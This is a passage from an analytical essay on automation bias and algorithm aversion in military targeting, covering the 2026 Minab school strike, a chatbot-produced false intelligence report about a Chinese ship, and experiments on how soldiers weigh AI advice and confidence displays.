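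If the military's account is right, the error rate for strikes could be much lower than the error rate for names, because analysts would have removed some mistaken names before a strike. Practice may also have differed between units and changed over time, so officers who describe 20-second reviews and officers who describe longer ones could both be telling the truth. The public evidence is largely anonymous testimony and official denials, and it is not enough to decide among these explanations. The reliability of the 10% figure is also unclear. It reportedly came from the military's own manual check of a few hundred names, and the result would depend on how strictly the checkers defined a militant.

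### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) cites a local prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 students. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports more than 170.

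The best-supported finding is that the Americans used outdated target data. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

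According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, at least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected its database entry.

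Maven's role is less certain. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and in May Klare called AI's role unclear. In September the Los Angeles Times, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, reported that staff had entered the site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and that its output included the site among the recommended targets for the first day.

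The claim that Maven nominated the school is unconfirmed, because these officials are unnamed and were describing a report that the Pentagon has not released. Even if their account is accurate, it does not show how much the software contributed. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had put the Revolutionary Guard's naval division high on its list. A competent human planner using the same database might also have ranked a supposed naval facility near the top, in which case Maven would have recommended a school even though it sorted the targets correctly.

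The strongest evidence of misplaced trust concerns a different task, flagging stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials said some Central Command personnel expected Maven to do this, though it is not clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If the officials and Palantir are both right, these users relied on a check that the software did not perform, which would be an error of omission.

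Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Users now have more reason to expect a warning when the intelligence is inconsistent, but to judge how much a missing warning should reassure them, they need to know how often the function misses inconsistencies.

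Other safeguards failed too. The Pentagon had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm team looked at the site. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone carried out an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. According to Military Times, a central question in the inquiries is whether a human verified the target. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and people involved in the review said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

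Stale data can cause this kind of error without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misplaced the intended target on a map and military databases did not show the embassy's current location. The Minab strike probably would not have happened without the outdated entry, and over-trust in Maven may have removed one of several chances to catch it. The public evidence does not show whether users who knew that Maven did not check its inputs would have had the time or staff to check them.

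The official inquiry began in March and has not settled the matter, though officials say it has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

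Central Command's report was still unpublished when The Atlantic wrote about information missing about the war, according to Lebanon 24's Arabic summary of the article, *هذا ما تخفيه واشنطن عن حربها على طهران*. Hezbollah's television channel, Al-Manar, dates the article to 22 November in *The Atlantic accuse l'administration Trump de cacher des informations*.

### The false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

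In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Citing unnamed sources, Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the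 report and found that the analyst had used AI to prepare it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false", although CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

The second use of AI probably caused much of the harm. Someone reading an answer in a chat window knows that a chatbot wrote it, and can ask where a claim came from or rephrase the question. In a standard report, the same claim looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources, and officers are used to trusting such reports. The reformatting hid the most obvious reason to doubt the claim without adding any evidence about the cargo.

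Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and once worked as an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty behind their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without adequate checking, but not the officers who received the report, if they didn't know that an algorithm was involved. They were trusting the analyst and the format, so even an officer with a perfectly accurate view of chatbots would have had no reason to apply it.

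How the officials caught the error is only partly known. Ynetnews reports that they decided to scrutinise the report shortly before the operation, and Keating notes that CNN's account does not show exactly how they found the mistake. They may have caught it through a routine check before a dangerous mission, which would probably catch the next such report too, or through one officer's hunch, which might not. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays a warning from intelligence experts that the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce.

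### Why these cases cannot show how common misplaced trust is

In at least three of these cases, the system deserved confidence for its main job, but people relied on it for a closely related one. Carlson treated a better radar as if it guaranteed a better identification, the Patriot crew trusted a missile-defence system to recognise aircraft, and some of Maven's users expected a tool that merges data to audit the data too.

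Information that could have corrected the error was often nearby. Carlson had it on USS Sides, and the 2019 analyst had put it in the wrong tool. The Patriot battery had no links it could use to ask other units. A commander who doubted the output would have known to look for such information, but would still have needed time and a working connection to get it.

The cases are weak evidence of how often operators trust a system too much, since we know about them only because something went badly wrong. To see how they can mislead, suppose a hypothetical force handles 10,000 recommendations, 5% of them wrong. Users who accept everything handle 1,000 of them. Careful users handle the other 9,000, following 4% of the wrong ones and rejecting 10% of the right ones. Users who accept everything would then account for 50 of the 68 wrong recommendations followed, despite handling only a tenth of all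 recommendations.

| | Users who accept everything | Careful users |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations handled | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 50 | 18 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 855 |

Users who accept whatever the software tells them handle only a tenth of the recommendations in this force, but they account for 74% of the 68 wrong recommendations that were followed. An inquiry that examined only those 68 cases might conclude that most users accept recommendations uncritically. The most common error is rejecting good advice, which happens 855 times. It would rarely lead to an inquiry, because when nobody strikes a target there is no damage to investigate.

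Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in 38 days, but there is no public count of how many of those strikes relied on outdated data or how many bad recommendations officers rejected. Near misses are even harder to count. The Chinese ship incident became public because people who knew about it talked to CNN, but the public is unlikely to hear about a false report that an officer quietly discards.

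The available explanations are also selective. The Navy investigated its own shootdown, Palantir has a commercial reason to blame the data, and officials who speak anonymously may want to shift responsibility to software or another office. Even an impartial investigator knows the outcome, which makes the missed warnings look more obvious than they were at the time. To estimate how common misplaced trust is, researchers would need a record of ordinary decisions, including the ones that turned out well.

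## Do military personnel trust algorithms too much or too little?

Experimenters, unlike accident investigators, can supply the advice and record every response to it. Several teams have run such experiments with military tasks, and their results seem at first to conflict. Some participants changed their answers because a machine disagreed with them, even though the disagreement was random. Others judged a machine's recommendation more strictly than a person's, or seem to have ignored it.

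### Identifying aircraft with an unproven adviser

The largest of these experiments used the general public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using wing taper and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. They first practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and feedback on each. They then had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten rounds, with some of the features partly or wholly hidden.

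In most rounds, a supposed team member then offered its own identification, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether this adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its answer was right. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

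Horowitz and Kahn expected switching to rise and then fall with a person's background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They theorized that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little think they understand it, and people who know a lot have learned where it fails. The middle group's overconfidence is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their grasp of a subject.

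Holding other characteristics constant, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least AI background switched answers 20% of the time after seeing an algorithm's recommendation, people in the middle 25%, and people with the most 16%. The rise from the lowest level to the middle was largest for familiarity, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, where the three figures were 19%, 29% and 22%. The estimates for people with the most AI background are the least certain because few respondents had that much. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was about 0.9.

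Less skilled people were also more likely to follow the algorithm's advice. Those who got none of the practice aircraft right switched more than 25% of the time on its advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. The perfect scorers were more influenced by how the researchers described the algorithm, switching about 20% of the time when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was not.

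None of these switching rates measures over-trust by itself. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it should have been right about half the time. Participants had no way to know this, and most did little better than guessing themselves. They averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice aircraft, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by deferring to an algorithm described as having "extensive testing", and might reasonably expect to gain.

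A result in the paper's appendix is more informative because it separates helpful switches from harmful ones. Among people who did badly in practice, when algorithmic advice led those with little AI background to switch answers, the new answer was better only about half the time, which is what switching at random would produce. Among those with the most AI background, the share was nearly 70%, which suggests they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

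### West Point cadets against the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited all 529 cadets taking a required course in international relations, offered a tiny amount of course credit, and got 236 complete responses. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

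The main comparison covers the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave the advice, because participants in those rounds could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%, a statistically significant difference. Rejecting correct advice, the paper's measure of algorithm aversion, was almost equally common in the two groups, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

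Cadets also responded to the description of the adviser. Counting algorithms and human analysts together, they switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or artificial made no significant difference to them. The young members of the public in the comparison group did not respond significantly to either feature. (The levels are less certain than the contrast. The text puts the cadets' overall switching rate at 6.5% and the public's at 11.6%, while the paper's descriptive tables give 14% and 23%, and the paper does not explain why one set is about half the other.)

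### Which trials belong in the denominator

A regression in the same paper gives much higher rates of automation bias, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, mostly because it uses a different denominator.

The 3.9% is 20 errors divided by 516 rounds. Those 516 appear to be all the easy rounds in which cadets got an algorithm's advice, whether it was right or wrong. With 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, and algorithmic advice in about 44% of those rounds, the total would be 519. But cadets could follow wrong advice only when the advice was wrong, which was in about half of these rounds. Dividing by that half roughly doubles the rate.

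| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with an algorithm's advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times participants followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if that was half of them | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression estimate, wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. It covers 870 trials, fewer than the 1,054 that halving would give, probably because some people skipped the attitude questions. The higher figures better measure how often people follow wrong advice when they get it, which is what a commander would want to know. In both sets of figures, the cadets' rate is a little under half the public's.

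The same check casts more doubt on the aversion figures. If the advice was correct in half of the cadets' 516 trials, the paper counts 229 of those 258 trials, or 89%, as rejections. That rate would be very surprising in a group that was otherwise doing the task sensibly. More likely, the count includes trials in which the cadet's first answer was already right. In those trials the cadet agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to switch, but a coding scheme that counts only switching as "following" would record them as aversion.

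Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right. If their first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate, the correct advice would have contradicted them in only about 59 of the 258 trials, so in at least 170 of the 229 apparent rejections they would have already agreed with the advice. The time limit probably lowered their accuracy, which would mean somewhat more real rejections. Even so, the 44.4% cannot support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people in both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, and it is weak evidence that cadets and civilians were equally averse.

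### Were the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's, but they inferred this from switching behaviour and did not ask the cadets how often they thought the adviser was right.

The response to testing is ambiguous for a similar reason. In service, a better-tested system probably is more accurate, so it makes sense to give its advice more weight. In this experiment, though, the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers randomised both. One reassuring sentence, which a vendor could also write, nearly doubled the cadets' switching rate even though it was no guide to performance.

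A simpler explanation for the cadets' low error rate is that they were good at identifying aircraft. They scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public group, and people who can do a task themselves have less need for advice. After adjustment for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower, so skill may not be the whole explanation. However, the practice score is a crude measure of skill because it is based on only five aircraft.

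The cadets' knowledge of AI is a weaker explanation. They scored well above the public on the AI background index (0.41 against 0.25), and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the result. But AI background did not significantly predict errors in the regression, and the gap between cadets and public remained after adjusting for it. The regression tested only for a linear effect of background, so it could miss the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn found. It also left out other differences between the groups. All the cadets attended an American academy in 2025, while the public group came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before many of them would have used a chatbot.

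The cadets' general opinions are consistent with a more guarded attitude. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Yet the cadets were also more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits. An officer could hold both of these seemingly sensible views about AI in general and still badly misjudge a particular targeting system.

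### Approving a strike

Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile doesn't depend on the participant's views about war, but approving a strike also requires judging how many bystanders' deaths the target would justify. For strike decisions, the evidence points towards aversion to algorithms.

*Black Box Warfare*, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. Participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either an AI system or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting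 Processes*.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky summarizes a study he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

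The researchers then tested whether fuller information changed this. According to a reader's notes beneath Schneier's post, the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data behind each recommendation. The abstract says that explanatory features reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further, saying that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and AI recommendations. Neither gives the size of the effects. "Reduced" is the safer word, because a gap that is no longer statistically detectable may be small rather than zero.

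These results show how participants treated software relative to people, but not that they trusted it too little. Officers might approve 80% of the strikes that analysts recommend and 70% of those that software recommends, when only 60% of either kind are sound. By the Israeli measure, these officers would be averse to the algorithm, even though they would approve too many of its strikes. The explanation result has the same limit, because raising approval of AI recommendations to the level for human recommendations is an improvement only if a well-informed officer would have approved the additional strikes.

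The link with collateral damage also needs careful reading, because expected civilian deaths can widen the gap in acceptance between analysts and software even if an officer's trust in each stays the same. Suppose an officer believes that the analysts are right 90% of the time and the software 80%. Under the rule given earlier for weighing errors, if a wrong strike is three times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 75% and the officer should accept both sources. If expected civilian deaths make a wrong strike six times as bad, the threshold rises to 86% and the officer should accept only the analysts. Whether the officer's 80% estimate is too low depends on how often the software has actually been right.

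*When it really matters* (2026) tested a clearer case in a laboratory experiment where participants could recognise that the algorithm was better than a human expert. They became less willing to use the algorithm when the decision was especially important. Changing the threshold cannot justify that choice, because the algorithm is the better source at any threshold and mistakes do the most harm when the stakes are high. The experiment was not military, but its result makes it more plausible that the Israeli gap partly reflects aversion to algorithms as well as caution.

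People may also object to taking moral advice from a machine, however accurate it is. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants advised by the robot often questioned its authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another thought the system useful for intelligence but not for advice. Such participants might still trust the same machine with a task like counting tanks. None of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, though few people who had done so would be likely to write it down.

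### What senior officers say they would trust

How much serving officers say they trust a system depends heavily on what it is for. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied trust in AI for strategic-level decisions using a conjoint experiment, in which the researcher describes an imaginary product, varies its features at random, and works out from people's ratings how much each feature matters. Lushenko ran it in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services choose their generals and admirals.

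His article for West Point's Modern War Institute describes a survey of officers' trust in battlefield AI. Nearly 100 officers each read nine descriptions of a new AI-enhanced technology in a war against a major power and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5, giving more than 800 ratings in total. The descriptions varied in nine features. Officers trusted a system more if it did something non-lethal such as collecting intelligence, if a human supervised it, and if it rarely misidentified targets. Trust also rose when the system reduced civilian casualties, protected friendly forces, contributed more to the mission or complied with international law. It fell sharply for systems that carried out lethal strikes autonomously.

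One officer wanted precision above 95% from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable". If precision means the share of targets that are correct, 95% is the threshold for someone who considers a wrong strike 19 times as bad as a missed target. Another officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

In November 2023 Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and tolerated more misidentified targets, particularly when the system contributed most to the mission. This does not necessarily show over-trust, because each respondent was told how precise the imaginary system was. Cadets who accepted a less precise system may have placed a higher value on completing the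 mission, or a lower one on avoiding mistakes.

These ratings show what officers want from a system before they have used it, so they cannot show whether the same officers would notice if a real system fell below 95%, or what they would do about it. The officers were also a convenience sample, as Lushenko acknowledges, and 800 ratings from 100 people provide less information than one rating each from 800 people.

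### When the user can see the target

Some decision aids annotate what the user is already looking at. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied such aids with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner controlling a remote weapon and watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger came close to friendly troops. They fired by clicking a mouse and had orders to do so only after positively identifying hostile intent.

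The researchers varied what the stranger carried, such as a rifle or a camera. In one set of films they also varied the stranger's clothes, and in the other the stranger's sex. Some scenes had labels that imitated object-recognition software. Some of these labels were correct and others incorrect, so the researchers could test whether the labels helped as well as whether they caused automation bias.

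Dobos and colleagues found neither too much trust nor too little. The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the correct decision. The researchers suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong.

The trainees did not always judge well by eye. In the first set of films, at the higher resolution, they were much less likely to decide correctly when a stranger had a camera instead of a rifle. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, as their format suggests, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, which means they shot most of the people carrying cameras. A correct label should have been most useful in this situation, so ignoring the labels may have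 led to avoidable errors.

The experiment was too small to establish that labels have no effect. For correct labels in those films, the estimated coefficient was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21, so they could have raised the odds of a correct decision by half or lowered them by a third. The model also estimates a single effect of labels for rifle and camera scenes together, so it could miss a benefit confined to the camera scenes. At lower resolution, trainees did somewhat worse without labels in the first set of films, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. People might well use labels more when they can't see clearly, but one nearly significant result among eight label coefficients is weak evidence for that.

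Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, got a very different result using a task built around uncertainty. In two experiments, participants tried to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a visual simulation and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot sometimes disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information about the target, but participants still reversed their identifications in response.

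Participants' responses depended little on what the robot was like. In the first experiment, a physical robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen. In the second, participants trusted the most human-like virtual robot only modestly more than the least human-like.

Participants over-trusted the robot if they believed its opinion was informative. That belief would have been partly reasonable, because people do not normally expect a researcher to give them an adviser that disagrees at random. The finding is still a concern for anyone who relies on human review to catch a faulty system. A real system can fail in a way that makes its output worthless, and a reviewer who is unsure of what they saw may be unable to tell.

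### Why the results differ

The experiments tested different decisions and counted different things, as the table shows.

| Participants | Decision | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 adults in nine countries | Is the aircraft friendly or hostile? | Changes of answer after advice | Most switching at middling AI background |
| 236 West Point cadets and 702 civilians | Same task | Switches to an algorithm's wrong answer | Cadets made about half as many errors per trial |
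| 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve this strike? | Approval of AI against human recommendations | More approval for human recommendations |
| Nearly 100 US war-college officers | How far would you trust this system? | Rating from 1 to 5 | Trust depended on use, precision and oversight |
| 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire? | Correct decisions with and without labels | No detectable effect of labels |
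| Participants in two robot experiments | Combatant or civilian? | Reversals after random disagreement | Participants reversed their answers |

Trust probably depends a good deal on how much users can see for themselves. The Australian trainees watched the stranger throughout and either did not need a second opinion or thought they did not, whereas Holbrook and colleagues gave participants a robot's opinion about something they were unsure of. The aircraft experiments are consistent with this, since switching was about three percentage points higher in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined a shorter time limit with a hidden feature, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from time pressure alone.

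Confidence in one's own ability has a similar effect. Participants who did well at identifying aircraft in practice switched less. In its own experiment, National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate with AI agents whose recommendations were more explainable, but that self-rated experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Such reluctance does little harm on easy cases, but more when the algorithm has detected something the expert missed.

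High stakes seem to push people towards a human adviser, whereas uncertainty pushes them towards the algorithm. This makes it risky to apply a result from one part of targeting to another. For example, a tired analyst with a blurred image might accept the software's label for a vehicle, while the commander who receives the resulting target might be suspicious of it because software recommended it. The analyst would be trusting the algorithm too much, and the commander may be trusting it too little.

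Aversion to algorithms also depends on the human alternative. In the nine-country survey, people switched most often on the advice of a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the algorithm to the human. The Israeli participants compared software with intelligence officers, whom many of them probably had reason to respect. They might have preferred the software to an inexperienced conscript.

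The experiments give little support to the claim that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. They also give little support to the claim that soldiers generally distrust algorithms too much, because the studies that found aversion or indifference did not compare participants' beliefs with a system's known hit rate. The best evidence of a specific military failing is that trainees shot people who were holding cameras while apparently ignoring labels, but this finding rests on a few coefficients from a small study.

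### What the experiments leave out of combat

None of these studies observed anyone in combat. Participants identified ten aircraft, watched 12 films or rated nine imaginary systems, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Fear of responsibility could make an officer in combat more cautious than a participant, or more willing to defer to the software if following it is easier to defend afterwards than overruling it.

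The volume of work differs even more. To illustrate the change in targeting, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. An officer who would scrutinise a single strike in an experiment might have little attention left for the fortieth strike in an afternoon. Participants also knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The Israeli results therefore do not refute the accounts of 20-second reviews in Gaza that officers gave to journalists.

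Participants also lack experience with the system. Busy people tend to miss the failures of a highly reliable aid, but participants who get random advice for 12 minutes have no run of successes to make them complacent. Such an experiment could find almost no automation bias in soldiers who would develop plenty of it after six months with a good system.

An army can also make the same errors even if its soldiers are unbiased. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation because the manual requires it has not misjudged the software, so a survey that tests people individually would not detect the problem.

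The cadet experiment also could not produce errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

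## Do confidence displays and explanations narrow the gap?

Participants in most of the experiments above knew at most one general fact about their adviser, such as whether it was still in testing. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, give the example of a system that got 99% of its test cases right. Even if that figure is accurate, an officer cannot tell from it whether the recommendation on the screen is wrong, or even whether the case resembles the test cases.

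A confidence display is a number, band or label that shows the user how likely an output is to be right. If the display is accurate, the user can follow high-confidence recommendations and check or reject low-confidence ones.

### What an accurate score is worth

A confidence score is calibrated if about 80% of the outputs marked 80% are right, and the same holds for every other score. The table sorts the 100 recommendations from the earlier example, of which 90 were right, by the confidence shown. The last column describes a worse system that shows the same scores but gets only 80 right.

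| Confidence shown | Recommendations | Right, if the score is calibrated | Right, if the score is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 49 | 45 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 80 |

Suppose again that a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target. An officer should then accept only recommendations that are at least 95% likely to be right. Without a display, an officer who cannot spot errors should reject all 100 and lose 90 units. With the calibrated display, the officer can accept the 50 marked 98%, which results in one wrong strike and 41 missed targets, a loss of 61 units.

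An officer who trusts the inflated scores will also accept the 50 marked 98%, but five of those are wrong. The loss is 135 units, compared with 80 for rejecting everything, so this officer would be better off without the display.

A calibrated score can still lack resolution. If the system in this example marked every recommendation 90%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the officer would learn only its overall accuracy.

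### Why a raw model score often misleads

An image classifier usually converts its internal scores for the possible labels into percentages that add up to 100. These look like probabilities, but the conversion doesn't check them against how often the classifier is right. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that many AI systems show too much or too little confidence, and that some language models give wrong answers very confidently.

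A score that was accurate on the test range can also be wrong in the field if hostile objects are rarer there, just as the share of correct flags fell in the drone example. If half the objects on the range are hostile, a calibrated score of "80% hostile" means the evidence is four times as common among hostile objects as among others. If only 5% of objects in the field are hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 19 that an object is hostile, so only about 17% of the objects marked 80% will be hostile.

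Unfamiliar objects cause a different error. A detector trained without images of inflatable decoys may label one a launcher with 97% confidence, because the decoy looks more like a launcher than like anything else in the training data. Cancro and colleagues therefore separate confidence in an answer from uncertainty about whether the input resembles the training data. They consider a high confidence score useless if the input is probably unlike anything in that data, so an officer would ideally see both measures.

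Engineers can correct a confidence score by comparing past scores with outcomes. If outputs marked 80% were right 65% of the time, the display should show 65%. But it takes about 250 outputs with known outcomes to estimate how often outputs in one confidence band are right to within five percentage points. Five bands on five types of terrain would require more than 6,000, and in a war many outcomes never become known.

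### Two early experiments

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested a confidence display on 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural network that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

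Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. Few studies measure both performance and beliefs about the system's accuracy. The same pilots were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. That benefit would carry over to decisions that can be reversed, such as where to send a drone, but not to a strike.

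According to Cancro and colleagues, "confidence" here meant how closely the current situation matched the network's training data. The result is therefore good evidence for warning users when a situation differs from that data, and weaker evidence for showing them a probability that the answer is right.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested a simpler approach, telling people how reliable a combat identification aid was overall. Bryant (2009) summarises their work in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defence research report. The aid imitated a device that sends a laser query from a soldier's rifle to a transponder on the target's helmet. A reply identifies a friend, but silence could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, so the soldier needs to know how often it means an enemy.

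Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability for themselves. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the direct link between belief and reliance was weak. Participants' trust and reliance became appropriate when the researchers told them the aid's true reliability.

To judge whether reliance was appropriate, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell enemies from friends from how readily they fire. The best readiness to fire depends on the aid. Let *p* be the share of silent targets that are enemies, and let shooting a friend or civilian be *r* times as bad as sparing an enemy. The soldier should fire only if what they see is more than

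*r*(1 − *p*) / *p*

times as likely to come from an enemy as from anyone else. If *r* = 1, this threshold is 1 when half the silent targets are enemies and 0.25 when 80% are. A soldier who wrongly believes that *p* is 50% will therefore demand four times as much visual evidence as necessary. If *r* = 9, the threshold is 2.25 even when *p* is 80%, so silence alone does not justify firing.

### Confidence scores in a recent experiment

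In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six additional aids. Eighteen participants used each aid.

The AI's suggestions alone helped little, because participants changed their answers about as readily for bad advice as for good. When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). When it was wrong, they abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers (46%). Their final answers were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the AI alone.

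Accuracy rose significantly (*p* = 0.004) after participants were shown the AI's confidence alongside their own. Their stated trust did not rise, but this doesn't count against the display, because the aim is better decisions. However, these participants were answering each question for the third time, so further thought may explain part of the gain. Groups of 18 are also too small to rank the six aids reliably.

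### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Li and colleagues asked 126 online participants to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They varied only the confidence the AI displayed, which averaged 60%, 70% or 80%. People working alone got about 65% right.

A second experiment, with another 126 participants, added a notice saying whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also got feedback on each of ten practice photographs and learned the AI's overall accuracy in the practice round.

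| | 60% shown | 70% shown | 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted, no notice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Advice adopted, notice and feedback | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy, no notice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy, notice and feedback | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

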